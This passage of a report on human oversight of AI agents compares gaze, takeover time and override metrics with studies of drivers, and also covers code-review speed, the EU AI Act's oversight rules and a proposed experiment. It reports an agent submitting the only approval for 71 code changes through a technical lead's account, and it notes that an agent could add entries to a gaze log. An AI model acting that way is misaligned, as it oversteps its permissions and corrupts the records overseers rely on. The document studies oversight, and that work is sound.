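| Off-road glances | Time spent looking away from the agent's work | Only if the agent acts quickly and nobody can undo the action |
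| Gaze entropy | Spread of gaze over instructions, output, logs and tests | It is ambiguous in both tasks |
| First look at the hazard | Whether the person looked at the deciding evidence before accepting | Partly, if researchers know where the error is |
| Takeover time | Time from the agent's request to the person's answer | Partly, but a very fast answer is often a bad sign |
| Override rate | Share of actions the person rejects, corrects or reverses | Yes, with the same need to know which actions were wrong |

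A driver who looks away misses what happens on the road, but someone supervising a coding agent can read everything afterwards and may have been checking another agent in the meantime. Looking away matters more if the agent is paying invoices and the person is supposed to stop bad payments as they happen.

Gaze entropy is no better a measure of oversight for AI agents than for automated cars. A person may miss an error with low entropy, because they read one irrelevant file thoroughly, or with high entropy, because they skimmed everything.

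The time of the first look needs more adjustment, because a careless reviewer may see an error sooner than a careful one. If the error is on line 900 of a 1,000-line file, a careful reader who starts at the top may take hours to reach it, while someone who scrolls straight through will see it within a minute. It makes more sense to record whether the person looked at the deciding evidence before accepting the work, and whether they looked long enough to read it. Researchers can do this in an experiment because they planted the error, but an employer usually won't know where the errors are.

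Takeover time in driving corresponds to the time a person takes to respond when an agent pauses to ask for help or permission. Unlike a moving car, a paused agent is not approaching an obstacle, so an extra minute often does little harm. A fast response may mean the person did not read the request.

The override rate carries over best, but as with cars, it means little unless we know which actions were wrong. With agents, the records can also be incomplete. One of Manji's engineers approved two changes on condition that someone fixed a misleading figure. GitHub, the platform that hosted the code, recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix.

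Some of the approvals may not have been human decisions, a problem that doesn't arise when a driver presses a brake pedal. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, 263 changes entered the company's main code, excluding routine updates by a bot. Every one had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through the technical lead's account. Manji, the technical lead, could not establish from the records who had decided to approve any of those 71.

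### How long does it take to read a code change?

The folded changes at Manji's company show that approving code can take far less time than reading it would. One engineer approved all eight changes, totaling 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, between 17:05 and 17:15, and wrote a review for each.

*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) gives about 100 to 200 lines an hour as the usual speed for inspecting code. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) reports 630 lines an hour, but its inspectors used checklists that directed them to particular parts, and its line count included blank lines and comments.

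| Reading speed | Time for 1,325 lines |
|---|---|
| 150 lines an hour | 8.8 hours |
| 630 lines an hour | 2.1 hours |
| 7,950 lines an hour | 10 minutes |

The review may have taken more than ten minutes, since the engineer may have started reading before 17:05. The same engineer approved the combined change again at 17:52. Even reading without a break from 17:05 to 17:52, the engineer would have had to read about 1,700 lines an hour. The change restyled the product's web pages, and this kind of change may be quicker to read than calculations.

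More likely, nobody tried to read every line. One of the two engineers told Manji that AI review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and usually reads "a good part" of the code. This may be a sensible use of time, but a person who checks only the agents' findings will miss any problem the agents missed.

Inspectors who read code faster can miss more errors without finding fewer per hour. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites a 1991 study by Russell in which inspectors found errors in 3.7 per cent of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5 per cent at 450 and 0.8 per cent at 750. That works out to 5.6, 6.8 and 6.0 errors an hour, so a company that counted only errors found per hour would not notice that the fastest inspectors missed far more than the slowest. These figures come from code written by people, and the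 rates for agents' code may be quite different.

An eye tracker could have shown which of the 56 files the engineer read and for how long, but not whether the review agents had already checked the rest properly.

### Are these two versions of the same task?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. The definition covers both autonomous vehicles and slower work, such as medical or judicial decisions. In each case, the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes if necessary, and then monitors the result.

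Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention. The table applies them to the drivers on the Gothenburg test track who hit an obstacle in plain view, and to the fruit-fly analysis.

| Precondition | Drivers who hit the obstacle | Scientist checking the fly analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | Yes, on the road ahead | Yes, but in the record of the agent's work, not in its results |
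| The person notices it | Usually | Only if they examine that record |
| The person interprets it correctly | Often not, because they expect the car to act | Probably, if they know the laboratory's methods |
| The person is able to act | Yes | Yes |
| There is a workable action | Yes, for about three seconds | Yes, they can run the analysis again |

The framework fits both tasks, but it would fit almost any supervisory job, so the fit is weak evidence that findings carry over. The framework is more useful for comparing where supervision fails. The drivers mostly failed at interpretation, whereas a scientist who checked only the fly results would never see the problem, so a reminder to look at the screen would not help.

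The best evidence that the findings are general comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which covers 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on particular lines. Over the same period, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, and the agents' changes did not get larger. This is much like the way drivers watch less after many trouble-free journeys. However, we would need to know which approved changes were faulty to tell whether the reviewers had become careless or had learned which changes were safe.

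Other records of code review point in the opposite direction. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of accepted agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of human review than human-written code.

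Both trends could be real, since more changes may get a review while each review becomes less thorough. For 40.1 per cent of the agent-written changes that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' code gets more independent review than people's code, or less, depends on whether these checks count as independent.

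Comments are also an uncertain guide to attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, and took this as a sign that they may be paying less attention. But as *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) points out, people may inspect a change without commenting. Tracking their gaze would show more directly whether they had read it.

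The evidence that overseeing agents is a different task from overseeing cars comes mostly from case studies, but it is hard to dismiss. The proxy fly and the shifted labels have no close equivalent in the driving experiments, where anyone who looked at the right moment could see the hazard. Passi and Singh emphasise that people delegate judgement to an agent as well as action. The agent in the laboratory, for example, chose its own method of averaging, whereas a Level 2 car follows the lane its driver has chosen. Gaube and colleagues also accept that overseeing several interacting agents in real time may be infeasible, and suggest limiting in advance what such systems can do.

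The reasons people fail to step in probably carry over to AI agents better than the methods for detecting those failures. Whether people are supervising a car or an agent, they can check it less when they have other work to do or when it has performed well for a long time. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent, which is also a concern with cars. But the time a driver spends looking at the road is a useful measure because the danger is there, and an agent's screen often has no equivalent place to watch.

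### What does the EU AI Act require?

The European Union has made human oversight of some AI systems a legal requirement. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation
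- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and medicine. These rules would probably cover an agent that shortlists job applicants but not one that restyles a website.

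These rules do not apply yet because an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

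In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a risk that providers will meet the requirement about automation bias by simply warning people that it exists. They argue that the measures must work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Article 26 also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

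### Could gaze show that a company complies?

Gaze could provide some evidence that people monitor a system, but it cannot show that they understand its output or have the authority to reject it. It is also unclear where they should look. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that the list of abilities overseers need under Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions a system's output but never its input. Someone overseeing a system that shortlists job applicants also needs to look at the applications to tell whom it wrongly rejected.

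Automation bias is particularly hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one decision is rarely enough, and that people may disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been. They suggest that experts could use the times of people's decisions to look for lapses of attention. A gaze record would be more informative. If someone approves 50 rejections in ten minutes, it could show whether they opened any of the applications.

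*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing compliance. An auditor can use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a system can meet every item while its overseer misses most errors. Researchers can instead have people oversee the system for a set time and measure how many errors they detect and correct. This is expensive, and the results may not apply to another workplace.

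Gaze would be most useful as part of the second kind of test. Suppose people miss 40 per cent of the planted errors in each of two companies' hiring systems. With one system they never open the rejected applications, and with the other they read them and still agree with the wrong decision. The miss rate alone would not distinguish these cases, but they probably need different fixes. The first company should probably change its screen layout or give reviewers more time, and the second should look at its reviewers' training.

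Continuous tracking at work would intrude much more on privacy. A gaze recording can show how fast someone reads, how tired they may be and what distracts them, even if the employer only wanted to know whether they opened a file. Langer and colleagues note that the Act prohibits some systems that infer emotions but allows systems that infer physical states such as fatigue, and they ask how the law should treat fatigue that is a symptom of depression. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* also lists employee evaluation as a high-risk use, so a company that used AI to rate its reviewers by their gaze might need human oversight of that system too.

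A company could reduce the harm by processing gaze data on the reviewer's own computer, keeping only a record of whether they looked at the relevant document, and deleting the rest. It would still need another way to assess people whose eyes the tracker cannot follow. Headset studies have found larger errors for people who wear glasses, and it would be unfair to rate reviewers poorly because the tracker works badly for them.

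Once people know that their gaze is used to judge their attention, some will look without paying attention. Drivers can already silence some in-car attention warnings with a brief glance at the road. Similarly, a reviewer who has to look at a file for 60 seconds could scroll through it slowly while thinking about something else. Even conscientious people might spend less time on useful checks that the tracker doesn't measure, such as running a test with real data.

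Tests with planted errors are harder to game, because the reviewer has to find the errors. But someone has to make sure none reach customers, and reviewers who know about them may start looking for the kinds of error the company tends to plant. They may also check more carefully because errors have become more common, which would make their oversight look better than it usually is.

Manji argues that a decision record is not independent evidence if an agent can write it. A gaze log has an advantage here because an eye tracker cannot record an agent's gaze, but an agent with access to the log file could still add entries. The company would need to store the log where its agents cannot change it.

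### A matched experiment

Studies of drivers and studies of people supervising AI agents have used different participants, and their tasks differed in pace, stakes and how often the system failed. A better test of which findings carry over would give the same people both tasks and match the tasks on these features as closely as possible.

In the driving session, each person would wear a VR headset and supervise a Level 2 car in a city for 40 minutes. The car would meet 100 situations that require a response, such as a vehicle stopping ahead. In the agent session, the same person would wear the same headset and watch an agent order office equipment on a large virtual screen. For each of 100 orders, the screen would show a colleague's request, the product description and the agent's choice, which people could judge without programming skills.

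Ten of the 100 situations in each session would contain a silent failure. The car would fail to slow down, or the agent would order fixed-height chairs for someone who asked for adjustable ones. Participants would lose £1 for each failure they missed and 50p for each needless override. Half would do the driving session first, and the two sessions would be a week apart.

The outcome would be whether the person braked or steered in time in the driving task, or rejected the order before the agent sent it in the agent task. The eye tracker would record whether they looked at the deciding evidence beforehand. In the driving task this would be the stopped vehicle, and in the agent task it would be the relevant lines of both the request and the product description. The vehicle and the lines of text would have to be large enough for the headset to detect reliably when the person looked at them.

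During half of each session, messages would appear on a second display, and participants could earn a small bonus by answering them. This would test whether competing work has the same effect in both tasks. In the agent session, half of the participants would have 24 seconds for each order, to match the average pace of the drive, and the others would have no time limit. If the driving results resembled only those of the timed group, the driving results would probably depend on time pressure.

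| Question | Result in favour of transfer | Result against transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Do messages reduce looks at the deciding evidence, and overrides? | Yes, in both tasks | Only in the car |
| Are people who look at the deciding evidence more likely to catch the failure? | Yes, by a similar amount in both tasks | Much more likely in the car, hardly at all with the agent |
| Does a model trained on gaze from the car predict which wrong orders new people miss? | Clearly better than guessing | No better than guessing |
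| Do people who catch more failures in the car also catch more wrong orders? | Yes | No, despite enough data to detect a link |

Answering the last question would take a lot of data. Suppose people's true chances of catching a failure average 60 per cent in each task, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Even if their true chances in the two tasks were perfectly correlated, luck would affect their scores so much that, with only four failures per task, the scores would have a correlation of about 0.29. The correlation would be about 0.51 with ten failures per task and 0.67 with 20.

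If 100 people took part and the observed correlation was zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.20 to 0.20. With ten failures per task, a true correlation above about 0.4 would be unlikely. With four failures per task, a true correlation of 0.6 would still be plausible, so the result would be only weak evidence against transfer. More failures would give better data, but participants would come to expect them, as they did in the simulator experiments where the steering went wrong in every trial.

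Positive results would apply to agents whose mistakes a person can find by comparing two short pieces of text. To test whether the results also apply to work like the fly analysis, researchers would need to repeat the agent session with biologists and put the deciding evidence in a long log.
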